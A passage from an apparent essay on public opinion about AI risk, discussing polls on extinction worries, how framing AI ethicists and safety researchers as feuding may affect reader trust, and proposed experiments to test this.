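
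A better study would question the same people several times and record what they read. Even then, people who already worry about AI may choose to read more about it.

Polls also show that people can believe in a danger without giving it much attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues. "Don't care" is too strong, since voters can care about AI and still rank prices and health care above it. But if belief in extinction so rarely puts AI among voters' top concerns, it is unlikely to be displacing concern about biased software.

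When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Both AI ethicists and AI safety researchers study human misuse of AI.

### The feud and trust

All of these studies are about belief in dangers. None of the experiments gave readers a story about AI ethicists and AI safety researchers attacking each other, or a profile of someone who warned about AI early, so this evidence doesn't show whether either kind of article lowers trust in the people it describes.

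Experiments on other science news give some reason to expect that presenting the AI debate as a feud would lower readers' trust. Trust in a source generally stays the same or rises when a reporter mentions a gap in the data or a margin of error. It tends to fall when the reporter attributes the uncertainty to disagreement among experts, and a heated dispute can damage both sides. A reporter covering AI can often present the same facts either as a gap in knowledge ("Nobody knows how to predict what a more powerful model will do") or as a fight ("experts clash over whether AI will kill us").

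The finding may not fully apply to AI. When scientists almost all agree, as they do on the safety of common vaccines, a story about a clash misleads readers and makes them trust the experts too little. AI researchers do disagree about extinction, so a reader who becomes less certain after reading about their dispute may be responding sensibly. AI ethicists and AI safety researchers also mostly study different questions, so a reader can believe both Buolamwini about face recognition and Hinton about future systems, which isn't possible when two doctors disagree about whether the same drug works. Coverage that presents the two groups as feuding may do harm by hiding the fact that readers can believe both.

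The closest test in the AI debate itself is YouGov's second poll of April 2023, which asked about the pause letter in three randomly assigned wordings. Support for a six-month pause was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the signers' fears, and 60% when it also mentioned critics who said the letter overstated the risks. Adding the critics made almost no difference, but only about 330 people answered each version, so the poll could easily have missed a difference of five points. Unlike the AI ethicists, the critics in the question also defended the benefits of AI research, and the question asked about a policy, not about trust.

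A proper experiment could use the Harwick hearing. Some readers would get the article in which Ana Reyes and Paul Lind trade insults, some a version in which they disagree politely, and some the article about the city's failure to test its program. All would then rate how much they trust Reyes and Lind. Without the polite version, a researcher could not tell whether the disagreement or the hostility had affected readers.

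The early-warner profile needs a different comparison. One group would read about Reyes's research and how she lost her job for it, and another would read only about the research. The version that includes her dismissal might raise trust in Reyes and lower it in Lind, even if Lind had no part in the dismissal. The researcher should also ask readers what Reyes had warned about, to find out how many thought she had predicted human extinction.

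Such studies would not be unusually expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in trust, a researcher would need about 1,600 readers for each version of an article. Testing three versions of the Harwick story would therefore take about 4,800 readers, the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study.
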